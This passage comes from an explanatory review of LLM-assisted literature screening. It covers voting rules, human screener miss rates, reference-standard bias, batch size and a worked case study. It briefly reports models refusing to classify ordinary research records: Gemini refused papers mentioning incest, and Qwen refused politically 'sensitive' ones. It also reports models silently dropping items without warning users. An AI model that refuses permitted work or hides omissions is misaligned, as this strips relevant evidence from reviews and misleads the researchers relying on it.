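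Dai and colleagues also recalculated the pooled results without the papers the models had missed, which few evaluations do. Most outcomes barely changed, but lymph node dissection in one meta-analysis and overall survival in another lost statistical significance. The models had kept 24 of 26 papers in the first meta-analysis and 9 of 10 in the second, so a recall of 90% did not guarantee the same conclusions. Dai and colleagues note that the studies behind both outcomes disagreed with each other and showed signs of publication bias, which would make the results fragile whoever did the screening.

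After reading the wrongly rejected papers, they loosened the criteria in the prompt, asked the models to reason step by step, ran the screening three times, and kept any paper that passed once. After full-text screening, recall rose from 0.87 to 0.98 and specificity from 0.96 to 0.98. Because they changed the prompt and the voting rule together, we can't tell from this test which of them helped. They also tested the new procedure on the same papers whose screening errors they had studied.

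### Larger panels and debates

With more voters, a team can require anywhere from one vote to all of them to include a paper. *SciLitBench* (2026) reports how F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall, changes as that number rises in two groups of models, one strong and one lenient. F2 was low when one vote was enough, because nearly every paper was included, and low again when almost every model had to agree. It peaked at 0.81 with three votes in the strong group and at 0.80 with nine in the lenient group, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for the best single model in each.

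To select papers, the benchmark's creators chose a more generous rule that included a paper if it got three votes from the strong group or four from the lenient one. Recall was perfect, precision was 0.275, and people had about 90% fewer records to read. The rule's F2 works out to only 0.65, and a team that chose the rule with the highest F2 would have picked one that misses relevant papers.

A large panel's majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Their majority vote was right 84% of the time, and the best single model was right 91% of the time. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. That figure is of little use for legal questions, because nobody knows in advance which model is right. It is more useful in screening, where a team can keep every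 paper that at least one model votes to include and have a person sort them from the full text.

Models can also debate before they vote. *SLMJury* (2026), which is about grading answers, not screening, describes one such procedure. Three models each give a verdict with reasons. Each is then given all three verdicts, criticises them and answers again. The debate stops when all three agree. If they still disagree after five rounds, the majority verdict is used.

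Debate between models might rescue a relevant paper if one model points to a phrase in the abstract that the others overlooked, but it might also lose one. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes earlier findings that debate can expose factual errors, but also that models can give in to social pressure and settle on a wrong answer. The only model that voted to include a relevant paper may change its vote during the debate, and then even a union rule cannot recover the paper. A team that tries debate for screening should therefore save the votes from before the discussion and have a person check any paper that had at least one vote for inclusion.

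### Leaving the disputed records to people

Several review teams in 2026 let models decide on a paper only when the models agree. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) gives the fullest account. GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet screen each record separately. If all three give the same answer, it stands, and people screen everything else. A paper can be excluded without a human reading it only if all three models reject it. The procedure is therefore as cautious as a union rule about excluding papers, but it also has people sort the records on which the models disagree.

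Their own review had 2,514 records. People first screened 471 of these, and the team revised the prompt 22 times until GPT-4 matched the human decisions well enough. The three models then agreed on 402 of the 471, wrongly rejecting one of 50 relevant papers. A majority vote on all 471 would have lost about 5 of roughly 65 relevant papers, judging by the published ratios.

Hilkenmeier and colleagues conclude from six such datasets that full agreement is more accurate than majority voting. The comparison isn't fair, because they score majority voting on all the records but full agreement only on those where the models agreed, which are easier. The better evidence comes from records that weren't used to write the prompt. The models agreed on 1,647 of these, which a research assistant later screened by hand. Of the 187 papers the assistant judged relevant, the models had kept 186.

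Agreement was less reliable in some of the other datasets. In one, with 173 records, three models gave the same answer on 27 relevant papers and rejected about 4 of them. In another, on measles, they rejected 12% of the relevant papers on which they agreed. No rule for combining votes would have caught these errors, because no model voted to include the papers.

To guard against this, Hilkenmeier and colleagues tell teams to stop if the models score too low on the records that people screened first. This works only if the score is a suitable measure. *Comparative Efficacy and Acceptability of Transdiagnostic Psychotherapies for Emotional Disorders*, the protocol for a review that will use DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, requires each model to agree with the human reviewers on at least 90% of a trial sample and the models to agree with each other on at least 95%. If 5% of the sample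 is relevant, two models that rejected every record would meet both requirements. The protocol also includes recall but sets no minimum for it. The 95% requirement may favour pairs of models that make the same mistakes.

Other teams use similar arrangements with weaker models. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* used two Llama models, which had a recall of 67.5% and 80% on a hand-labelled sample, and people settled disagreements and uncertain cases. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations, DeepSeek and Mistral models screened records without access to each other's answers, and a person decided on the disputed ones. According to its methods section, agreement between models indicates consistency but does not measure accuracy.

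Models also sometimes fail to vote. Gemini refused to classify 15 of Hilkenmeier and colleagues' records, apparently because they contained words such as "incest" and "child trafficking". Because such refusals depend on the subject, a script that counted them as votes to exclude could disproportionately remove studies of the most serious cases from a review on child abuse. If the review requires full agreement, a record with a missing vote goes to a person.

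The most cautious arrangement keeps both human reviewers and adds a model. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues tried this in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, with GPT-5 screening full texts for orthopaedic reviews. The model agreed closely with the human reviewers' final decisions, but few papers were relevant, so the estimates are uncertain. The agreement is reassuring, but measuring what the third vote adds requires counting the papers that both people rejected, the model kept, and a further reading showed to be relevant.

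## How often human screeners err, and how their choices are biased

Human screeners also miss relevant papers. Their miss rate is the standard a model has to beat, and it affects the model's score because most tests treat human decisions as the correct answers.

### What one screener misses

*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial with 280 people on Cochrane Crowd, a website where volunteers screen research. After a training exercise, each person screened 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic. The 2,000 abstracts came from two published reviews, which supplied the reference standard, and about 12 people screened each one.

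Single screeners missed 13.4% of the relevant papers (95% interval 8.8% to 19.4%), and pairs missed 2.5%. If the two screeners' mistakes had been unrelated, pairs would have missed 1.8% (0.134²), so some papers were probably hard for everyone. Pairs also kept 31% of the irrelevant records, while single screeners kept 21%. In a search with 100 relevant and 1,900 irrelevant records, a second screener would recover about 11 relevant papers and add about 200 records to read, or 18 for each paper recovered.

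Experienced reviewers miss fewer relevant studies. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, collected four evaluations in which nine reviewers carried out 23 single screenings. The median share of relevant studies missed was 5% overall, 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the other three, one of whom missed 58% in one review. These figures probably understate how many studies the reviewers missed, because three of the four evaluations used the results of double screening as the reference standard, so a study that both readers had rejected did not count as missed.

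Two of the evaluations also recalculated the reviews' meta-analyses without the missed studies. In one, by Pham and colleagues (2016), two reviewers each screened the records of three reviews on food and public health. The less experienced reviewer missed 11 of 19 studies, 7 of 36 and 3 of 18, and the findings changed substantially each time. The experienced reviewer missed 2, 2 and none, with little or no effect on the findings. Losing 3 of 18 studies can therefore be enough to alter a review's conclusions, but one person's errors caused all three changes, so they don't show how often a single screener would have this effect. Both reviewers missed the smallest share of studies in the review with the narrowest question, which covered one population, one intervention and one pathogen.

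In *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) examined nearly 279,000 decisions on abstracts from 25 reviews by one American centre. They counted a decision as an error if it differed from the final list of included studies. The error rate was 10.8%, ranging from 5.8% in haematology to 21.1% in primary care. This is not a miss rate, because it counts wrong inclusions as well as wrong exclusions.

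Most of these errors were harmless. A screener who follows instructions and keeps an unclear abstract is counted as making a false positive error if the full text later rules the paper out. At least three quarters of the errors must be false positives, because wrong exclusions can account for no more than about 2.7% of decisions. At this centre, one vote was enough to send a paper to full-text screening, so at most one of the two screeners can have rejected any paper on the final list. Those papers made up 5.5% of the records.

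Wang and colleagues conclude that a tool with an error rate similar to that of human screeners is "likely adequate". By their measure, a tool that rejected every abstract would have an error rate of 5.5%, half the human rate.

People who re-screen someone else's finished review tend to miss more papers. The three researchers who re-screened 800 Cochrane records for Sanghera and colleagues missed between 22.5% and 28% of the included papers. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint about the otto-SR screening workflow, graduate-level researchers missed 18.3% across five reviews. These screeners had not written the criteria, and they saw only abstracts, whereas the reference standard was based on full texts. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a regularly updated review, volunteers from Cochrane Crowd missed 14 of 123 eligible studies after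 training on only five practice records.

| Measured or collected by | Screeners | Relevant papers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues | One volunteer | 13% |
| Gartlehner and colleagues | Two volunteers | 3% |
| *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* | Volunteer crowd | 11% |
| Waffenschmidt and colleagues | One experienced reviewer | 3% (median; range 0–21%) |
| Waffenschmidt and colleagues | One less experienced reviewer | 13% (median; range 0–58%) |
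| Sanghera and colleagues | One researcher, re-screening | 23–28% |
| *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* | Graduate-level researchers, re-screening | 18% |

### When most screeners misjudge the same paper

A majority vote among people fails if most of them misread an abstract. In *The Promise and Challenges of Using LLMs to Accelerate the Screening Process*, Huotala, Ralph and colleagues (2024) asked 16 researchers and 13 master's students to screen 20 abstracts from a published review of time pressure in software engineering. The review had included ten of the papers and excluded the other ten. Huotala and colleagues chose difficult cases, such as papers that mentioned time pressure only as a reason for building a tool.

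The researchers were right 73% of the time and the students 64%. ChatGPT had simplified half of the abstracts each person read, which saved about ten seconds per abstract but did not affect accuracy.

The screeners' majority vote agreed with the original review on 17 of the 20 papers, while the three best individuals agreed on 19, 18 and 18. All three of the majority's errors were relevant papers that it rejected, so its recall was 7 out of 10. Between 24% and 41% of the screeners judged each of those three papers correctly. Keeping every paper that anyone voted for would have included all three, but also nine of the ten irrelevant papers.

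A team cannot reliably predict who its best screener will be. Research experience and scores on a scientific literacy test both predicted accuracy in this study, but together they explained only a third of the variation. GPT-4 did about as well as the average person when its prompt included worked examples, and no combination of model and prompt did significantly better than people.

### From missed papers to biased selection

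These studies count missed papers, but the misses may be random. Selection bias is harder to measure because a researcher has to know what the missed papers found, who wrote them, and what the screener thought of both. Neither the error rate from Wang and colleagues nor the counts from Waffenschmidt and colleagues include this information.

Allegiance to a theory may also bias screeners. For example, a review of a psychological therapy might include only trials in which therapists delivered it "adequately". A screener who helped develop the therapy may suspect poor delivery whenever a trial found no benefit, and exclude the trial. A second screener from the same research group may well agree, so double screening would not expose the bias. To test for it, a team could hide the results from the screeners, or ask people with opposing views to screen the borderline papers.

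Recognising a paper's authors can help a screener judge it correctly, but can also put papers by unfamiliar authors at a disadvantage. A screener who knows that a certain group always tests its tools in companies may correctly keep its paper even if the abstract does not mention a company. The same screener would reject an equally relevant paper by strangers if its abstract were equally vague. Studies of citation, a related kind of selection, have found such preferences. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025) summarises research showing that women's papers receive fewer citations than men's, partly because researchers favour authors of their own gender and because men and women differ in how much they cite themselves. Eligibility criteria should leave screeners less room for such preferences than researchers have when choosing references, but these findings cannot show how much less.

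Language can bias screening when a team excludes some languages in advance, or when reviewers misjudge papers that aren't in their own language. Waffenschmidt and colleagues, for example, accepted only evaluations in English and German. In *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues (2022) found one test of the second problem, from a review of treatments for fibromyalgia. English-speaking reviewers assessed full texts in other languages and wrongly excluded 6 of 53 studies (11%), including 2 of 16 in German and 1 of 7 in Chinese. Affengruber and colleagues give no matching figure for papers in English, so the reviewers might have made as many mistakes without the language barrier.

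A team can also change its criteria after seeing which papers they let in. Affengruber and colleagues planned to include studies that formally tested what predicts a wrong exclusion, but found none. In June 2021, several months after their last search, they amended the protocol to accept studies that merely described the excluded papers. This seems reasonable, since they were responding to a lack of studies and recorded the date and the reason. But a team could also tighten a criterion to remove an awkward result, and without a dated protocol a reader could not tell the difference.

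*Analyzing the Impact of Automated User Assistance Systems* (2020) lists its authors' subjective choice of criteria as a threat to validity, and reports that three researchers screened separately to reduce selection bias. Separate screening can catch a person who applies a criterion unevenly, but it does not help if the criterion is biased, because three careful people will agree on the wrong papers. A model that follows the same criterion will reproduce the bias.

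### Errors in the reference standard

Whether people's mistakes raise or lower a model's score depends on whether the model made the same mistakes.

| People's mistake | Model's decision | How the test counts it | Effect on the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a relevant paper | Keeps it | False positive | Precision and specificity too low |
| Rejected a relevant paper | Rejects it | Correct exclusion | Recall usually too high |
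| Kept an irrelevant paper | Rejects it | False negative | Recall too low |
| Kept an irrelevant paper | Keeps it | Correct inclusion | Precision too high |

Suppose 100 papers are relevant and people found 90 of them. A model keeps 78 of those 90 but only 2 of the 10 that people missed. Its measured recall is 78 out of 90, or 87%, while its true recall is 80%. If it had kept the same share of both groups, the two recall figures would match. Measured recall therefore overstates true recall when a model tends to miss the same papers as people.

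Bannach-Brown, Przybyła and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithms for systematic review*, looked for such mistakes in a review of animal studies of depression. Two people had screened each of 5,749 records, and a third had settled disagreements. The researchers trained an older kind of classifier on four fifths of the records and had it score the remaining fifth, repeating the process until every record had a score. An experienced reviewer then rechecked the 75 records on which the classifier and the people differed most.

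The human screeners had been wrong on 47 of the 75 records, excluding 36 relevant papers and including 11 irrelevant ones. These errors amount to only 0.8% of all the records, but the 36 excluded papers were nearly 5% of those then known to be relevant. The true number of errors is probably higher, because the reviewer stopped rechecking after five consecutive records that the screeners had judged correctly.

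The researchers then checked the 1,251 records they had set aside for testing and found eight more relevant papers that people had excluded and the classifier had kept. Correcting the reference standard raised the classifier's precision from 50% to 52.6%, although the classifier had not changed.

The search that supplies the records can also inflate measured recall. *Screening for in vitro systematic reviews* describes a search that was accidentally broader than planned. It led to 319 relevant studies, of which the planned search would have found only 133. With the planned search alone, human screening would have appeared to have a recall of 92.5%, which the researchers call inflated. A likely reason is that studies with obvious wording are easier both to find and to recognise.

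Syriani and colleagues list the manual labels as a threat to their ChatGPT results, and they chose reviews that were peer-reviewed or that they had worked on themselves. But having worked on a review does not settle the doubtful cases. Two of the researchers who tested the 29 screeners had also written the original review, and they maintain that the three disputed papers belong in it, although most of the screeners disagreed.

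Researchers usually look for human screening errors by re-examining the records on which the model and the reference standard disagree. This misses any record that both wrongly rejected. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, nobody opened the full text of the 209 records that all of the original screening workflows had rejected, and a later model run found two among them that should have gone to full-text reading.

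### The case for accepting a model's errors

The argument for using a model starts from these human errors. If a lone screener misses 13% of the relevant papers, and journals publish reviews that relied on one, it seems inconsistent to demand perfection from a model. Its errors and biases only have to do less damage than those of the people who would otherwise do the screening.

The otto-SR preprint reports the strongest figures for this defence. The workflow's recall was 96.7%, against 81.7% for graduate-level researchers, and its specificity was almost the same, at 97.9% against 98.1%. At these rates, in a search with 100 relevant and 1,900 irrelevant records, the workflow would miss about 3 relevant papers and keep about 40 irrelevant ones, while a researcher would miss about 18 and keep about 36.

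The workflow also found 114 eligible studies for 12 Cochrane reviews, whose original authors had found 64. Two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost one. The preprint both repeated and updated the reviews, so some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches. An earlier version, Bobrovitz (2025), reported that the original authors had probably missed a median of two studies per review.

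A script can also withhold the authors' names and send the same instructions with every record. Human screeners get tired, and they often recognise a colleague's paper from its title.

All this is a good reason to try a model. Whether its errors are acceptable in a given review depends first on how many it makes there. Averages are a poor guide, because the number of relevant papers missed varies widely between reviews, for people and models alike. The otto-SR figures come from medicine and one workflow. A team in another field needs to have the model and its own screeners judge the same sample of its records and compare their recall.

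The standard a model must meet also depends on whom it replaces. A model that replaces a lone screener has to miss fewer papers than that person, but a model that replaces one of two screeners has to catch the papers that the other misses. In the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, the second person recovered about 81% of the papers that the first had lost, and a model would have to do the same. Its overall recall does not show whether it can, because a model with 90% recall might still reject most of the papers that the person misses.

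People and models seem to share some mistakes but not others. Affengruber and colleagues describe a scoping review in which pairs of people wrongly excluded 11 of 134 eligible publications because the titles and abstracts were uninformative. A model that reads the same abstracts has no more information. The team recovered all 11 from the reference lists of included papers, a check that would also catch some of a model's errors. But the classifier in the depression review found 36 papers that two people and an arbitrator had missed, although it had learned from those people's decisions. A team can measure the overlap by taking relevant papers that one of its screeners missed and counting how many the model also misses.

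### One model in many reviews

Different teams miss different papers. If three teams review the same topic and each independently has a 13.4% chance of missing a particular paper, all three will miss it about one time in 400. If all three use a model that consistently rejects the paper, none of the reviews will include it, and comparing them won't reveal the omission.

This contrast is too favourable to people, who also share training, languages and ideas about what counts as good research. Teams that use the same model may write different criteria and prompts. But thousands of teams can use one company's model, and no individual screener can influence that many reviews.

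Derdouri and Masago (2026), in *LLM Workflow for Land-Use Prediction Evidence Synthesis*, observed a small bias of this kind when they used Alibaba's Qwen Max to review research that predicts how countries will use their land. The hosted model refused to process 7 of 2,084 candidate papers because it classed them as politically "sensitive", and the refusals were concentrated among papers on contested regions. That is only 0.3% of the papers, far fewer than a human screener typically misses, but any team that sent those papers to the same service could lose them too, leaving a gap in its evidence on those regions.

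The evidence on author gender comes from tasks other than screening. In a study by He, four models read the title and abstract of a research article and picked the ten most relevant papers from a list of 20 to 48 that it might cite. The papers were real, but He replaced the authors' names with clearly male or female ones, so that each paper appeared under both. GPT-4o favoured papers with male names whenever the list contained more of one gender than the other. No model showed a significant preference when the numbers were equal. Instructions to avoid bias helped only a little.

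The preference may not carry over to screening, because choosing ten papers from a list means ranking them against each other, whereas screening usually means checking one record against fixed criteria. A screening script can also leave out the names, which would remove any direct effect of a name, but a model may still favour topics or methods that are more common among men.

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, found signs of such an indirect effect. They compared ChatGPT's quality scores for 89,744 British journal articles with expert scores, without giving ChatGPT the authors' names. Relative to the experts, ChatGPT ranked articles with a male first author higher in 23 of 34 subject areas. The gender difference was statistically significant in 13 areas and favoured men in 11 of them. Most differences were small, and the expert scores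 were averages for whole departments, which could partly explain the pattern. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that topic and method may also explain some of the difference, since earlier work found that ChatGPT scores experiments and statistics higher than surveys.

The direction of a bias can depend on the model. Kousha and Thelwall describe an experiment in which Vasu and colleagues changed only the author details on 252 conference papers. Gemini and Llama tended to rate papers with male names higher, while GPT-4o mini and Mistral tended to favour female names. Combining models from different companies might therefore offset their biases about names, but the models may still share other biases. *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that several models favoured recent papers, highly cited papers and papers by larger teams when asked to recommend literature. A screening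 prompt does not normally include citation counts, but a model may recognise a famous paper from its title.

None of these experiments fills the gap that Kitchenham and colleagues noted, because none measured whether a model wrongly excludes eligible papers more often when they are by women or from outside the English-speaking world. A team could test this by screening the same eligible abstracts twice, changing only the authors' names or the language, and counting the decisions that change. This is easier with a model than with people, who may remember the abstract from the first round.

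## One researcher, four students and ChatGPT on the same 1,131 records

In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig had people and models screen the same records with the same criteria, as part of a real review. They registered their plan before screening began.

The review was about gaze in social interaction, such as what people infer when someone looks at them or avoids their eyes. This topic is hard to screen because a paper can use eye tracking without examining what a look means to people, while another can study that meaning but describe it as communication or social inference.

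The search produced 5,291 records. Figalová, who led the review, discarded 4,160 of them by title alone and then screened the remaining 1,131 by title and abstract. Four master's students in psychology split the same 1,131 records, so one student read each. The researchers also ran the records through the ChatGPT and Gemini websites seven times, using GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every screener could answer "unclear", which counted as a vote to keep.

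A paper went forward to full-text reading if any of four of these nine screenings kept it: Figalová's, the students', and one run each of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. This rule selected 922 papers, and the team could obtain 859 of them. Figalová read all 859 and judged 316 eligible. Recall in the table is the share of those 316 papers that each screening kept.

| Screening | Helped choose papers to read | Records kept | Eligible papers lost | Recall |
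|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figalová | yes | 477 (42%) | 54 | 82.9% |
| Four students | yes | 509 (45%) | 56 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, files of 100 | yes | 493 (44%) | 55 | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, files of 100, repeated | no | 509 (45%) | 54 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4, groups of 10 | no | 503 (44%) | 64 | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4, all at once | no | 391 (35%) | 105 | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3, files of 100 | yes | 714 (63%) | 72 | 77.2% |
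| Gemini 3, all at once | no | 667 (59%) | 107 | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, files of 100 | no | 641 (57%) | 51 | 83.9% |

Given files of about 100 records, GPT-5.4 did as well as the people, and each missed about one eligible paper in six. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed slightly fewer but kept over 130 more records than any of the others. The difference in recall is well within the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for Figalová alone runs from 78.5% to 87.0%.

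GPT-5.4 saved a lot of time. Figalová spent about 20 hours screening, and the students spent about 27 hours between them. The first GPT-5.4 run took about 75 minutes, and a person had to attend to the website for perhaps 12 to 24 of those minutes.

### A hundred records at a time, or all of them

When GPT-5.4 received all 1,131 records in one file, it missed 50 more eligible papers than when it received them in files of 100. It also kept 102 fewer records, which would look like a useful reduction in work to a team that did not know how many eligible papers were missing. Figalová and colleagues tried the single file only once with each model, but the two runs with files of 100 differed by only one eligible paper in total, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap of 50.

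Gemini 3 did even worse with the single file. It kept 59% of all the records and 66% of the eligible ones. A random selection of the same size would keep about 59% of the eligible records, so the model was only a little better than chance.

Smaller groups did not help further. GPT-5.4 lost 64 eligible papers when it screened ten records at a time, compared with 55 for files of 100. In the ten-record test, the model worked through a file of about 100 records in one conversation, stopping after every ten until Figalová typed "next", so the earlier records and answers stayed in its input. It also had to justify each decision, and at the end it copied its decisions into a spreadsheet that the researchers did not check row by row. Any of these differences could have affected the result.

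*Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) tested more systematically how the number of records in a batch affects screening. Four models screened 790 records, 93 of them relevant, from a Cochrane review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. A script gave them the records in batches of 1 to 790, ten times for each batch size.

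The limit depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro still had a recall of 0.98 with all 790 records in one prompt. GPT-5 had a recall of 0.97 with 100 records but could not return a usable table for 400. GPT-5 mini's recall was 0.99 with 100 records, 0.88 with 200 and 0.48 with 400. The last result is the most worrying because the tables still had the right number of rows. A script that checks only for missing rows would have accepted them, although the model had rejected about half of the relevant papers.

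Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 0.85 when it screened records one at a time and 0.98 when it screened them in batches of 200. The other records in a batch may have helped by giving the model something to compare each paper with, but the experiment did not test this.

These recall figures are probably somewhat high. When GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted the original label in all ten single-record runs, two reviewers rechecked the record, knowing what the models had answered. They reclassified five papers from relevant to irrelevant, which raised the scores of any model that had rejected them. Earlier versions of the Cochrane review may also have been in the training data. Fagerberg and colleagues argue that this matters less for comparing batch sizes, since each model is compared with itself.

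Long prompts contain both more text and more items. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tried to separate the two. They gave 16 models up to 2,000 short items and asked for a total, such as the number of positive film reviews. Every model could classify each item correctly when given that item alone. Success fell slightly at 20 to 100 items and had almost collapsed by 1,000. Filler that more than doubled each item's length made little difference, so the number of items seems to matter more than the amount of text.

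Screening tolerates more errors than this test, in which one wrong item makes the total wrong. A model that misjudged one item in a thousand would be an excellent screener, yet it would get all of 1,000 items right only 37% of the time. The models' failure to warn the user is more relevant to review teams. In 171 cases a model left out some of the items, and it suggested working in smaller batches in only 27 of those.

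A team therefore has to find a batch size that works for its own model and records. *Retrieval-to-abstraction LLM-assisted literature synthesis* describes a team that chose 25 titles per prompt after pilot tests.

### The same prompt on consecutive days

Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on files of 100 records on 17 March 2026 and repeated the procedure the next day with the same prompt, files and record order. The two runs made the same decision on 91.7% of the records. Of the 94 records on which they differed, 29 were eligible papers. A team that used only the first run would have read 14 of those papers and missed the other 15, which the second run kept. Recall doesn't show this disagreement because it was almost the same in both runs, at 82.6% and 82.9%.

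Yet these 29 papers are the smaller part of the problem. The table shows what the two runs did with all 316 eligible papers.

| | Repeat kept | Repeat lost |
|---|---|---|
| **First run kept** | 247 | 14 |
| **First run lost** | 15 | 40 |

If the misses were unrelated, the repeat would have lost the same share of papers whether or not the first run had lost them. The expected number lost by both would be

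55 × 54 / 316 = 9.4.

In fact, both runs lost the same 40 papers, more than four times as many. The model mostly repeated its mistakes, and the second run recovered only 15 of the 55 papers that the first had lost.

Two runs are too few to show how many of the 40 eligible papers that both rejected would be recovered by a third. The counts fit a model that always rejects about 39 particular papers and has a 6% chance of rejecting any other, in which case a third run would recover about one of the 40. They fit equally well if the model has a 73% chance of rejecting each of about 74 papers and never rejects the rest. A third run would then recover about 11, but a team that kept every paper chosen by any of the three runs would still lose about 29, or 9% of the eligible papers.

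### Choosing a second screener

The benefit of a second screener depends on which papers the first one missed. The next table combines pairs of screenings under a union rule and compares the number of eligible papers that both missed with the number expected if their misses were unrelated. All the GPT-5.4 and Gemini runs in the table used files of about 100 records.

| Pair | Records kept | Recall | Eligible papers lost by both | Expected if unrelated |
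|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figalová and the students | 647 | 98.1% | 6 | 9.6 |
| Figalová and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 762 | 98.1% | 6 | 8.7 |
| Figalová and GPT-5.4 | 648 | 97.2% | 9 | 9.4 |
| The students and GPT-5.4 | 648 | 93.7% | 20 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 820 | 93.4% | 21 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 and its repeat | 548 | 87.3% | 40 | 9.4 |

GPT-5.4 helped Figalová almost as much as the students did. Of the 54 papers Figalová had missed, the students recovered 48 and GPT-5.4 recovered 45, with almost the same amount of extra reading. This is a strong result for the model because the students needed 27 hours.

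Pairing GPT-5.4 with a second run of itself worked much less well than pairing it with Figalová, although the second run had the same recall as Figalová, because the two runs made the same decision on 92% of the records. Figalová agreed with GPT-5.4 on only 71% and with the students on 73%, so each member of those pairs could correct many of the other's mistakes.

Repeating the run added 55 records to the reading and 15 eligible papers. That is fewer than four extra records to read for each extra eligible paper, about the same rate as adding the students to Figalová. A team that already has the script might as well run it twice, as long as it does not count the second run as an independent reader.

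Seven eligible papers were each kept by only one of the nine screenings, six by Figalová and one by the students. The models kept six eligible papers that both human screenings had missed, but none of these counts as a unique find because at least two model runs kept each one.

### The 209 records nobody checked

The four screenings that chose papers for full-text reading all rejected the same 209 records. Nobody opened those papers, so any eligible ones among them are missing from the 316. The same problem occurs with diagnostic tests. If a hospital does biopsies only on patients whose scans look suspicious, it never learns how many cancers the scans missed. Catalog of Bias calls this *Partial reference bias*, and other researchers call it partial verification.

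The effect can be large when two tests miss the same cases. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) describes a breast cancer trial in which both screening tests missed 81 of 335 cancers. The investigators found these only because they had planned an extra period of follow-up. Without it, they would have counted 254 cancers, and the measured recall of each test would have been about a third too high.

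The two GPT-5.4 runs show how this could happen in a review. A team that had no human screeners and read only the papers that at least one run kept would have found 276 eligible papers. It would have calculated a recall of 95% for each run, instead of 83%, because it would not have known about the 40 eligible papers that both runs rejected.

Figalová and colleagues avoided most of this error by using four quite different screenings to choose the papers. Some of it must remain, and it affects the pairs more than the single screenings, because a paper that Figalová and the students both wrongly excluded counts against them only if GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 kept it.

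Reviewers have a way to estimate such hidden losses from the overlap between two screeners. Edwards, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews*, used this kind of method when pairs of reviewers screened 22,571 records. Of the 262 eligible papers that Figalová kept, the students kept 212 and lost 50. The students also kept 48 that Figalová had lost. If they missed papers at the same rate in both groups, the number that both lost should be about

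48 × 50 / 212 = 11.

The team found six, which leaves about five among the unread papers. A cruder calculation gives a similar number. Both human screenings had rejected 275 of the papers that the models sent to full-text reading, and six of those 275 were eligible, about 2%. At that rate, the 209 unread papers would include about five eligible ones.

Both estimates are rough. The first is too low if Figalová and the students tended to overlook the same papers, and the second is probably too high, since the models had also rejected all 209. If five is about right, Figalová's recall would fall only from 82.9% to 81.6%, but the number of papers that both human screenings missed would nearly double, from 6 to 11, lowering their joint recall from 98.1% to 96.6%.

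The overlap method assumes that the two screeners miss papers independently, so it fails badly for two runs of one model. For the GPT-5.4 runs, it predicts that both missed 14 × 15 / 247, or about one paper, but both actually missed at least 40. A team that relied on this estimate would conclude that it had found nearly all the papers.

Some comparisons remain valid despite the hidden papers. *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests* explains that researchers can still compare two tests when they verify only the cases that at least one of them flagged. Figalová kept 262 eligible papers and the first GPT-5.4 run kept 261, and that ratio stays the same no matter how many eligible papers all four screenings rejected. Hidden papers cannot close the gap between the human pair and the two GPT-5.4 runs either, because the first run also rejected all 209.

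The comparison is less fair to the five model runs that were not used to choose papers for full-text reading. If one of them kept an eligible paper that all four screenings used for that choice had rejected, the paper did not count toward the run's recall. The GPT-5.4 run with groups of ten kept 13 of the 209 records. Eleven were clearly outside the review's scope, but two should have gone to full-text reading. The researchers reread these abstracts only after they had fixed the set of papers to read and the totals for their calculations, so the recall figures did not change. It is unknown whether either of the two papers was eligible.

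Specificity is distorted in the opposite direction, as *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes for medical tests. Figalová's specificity was 67% among the papers the team read. If all 209 unread papers were irrelevant, it would be 76%, because Figalová had rejected them all.

Catalog of Bias suggests verifying a random sample of cases when checking them all is impractical. Here, a full check of the 209 papers would have been feasible, since Figalová read 859, but it would still have missed the 63 papers that the team could not obtain.

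### One person's idea of an eligible paper

Figalová screened the 859 papers by title and abstract, then read the full texts and decided alone which were eligible. Figalová could not see the earlier decisions during the full-text reading but may have remembered some, and would have applied the same understanding of the topic, right or wrong, to both tasks.

This probably favours Figalová over the other screeners, by an unknown amount. But Figalová judged 54 papers eligible after rejecting their abstracts, so the full-text decisions did not simply repeat the first ones.

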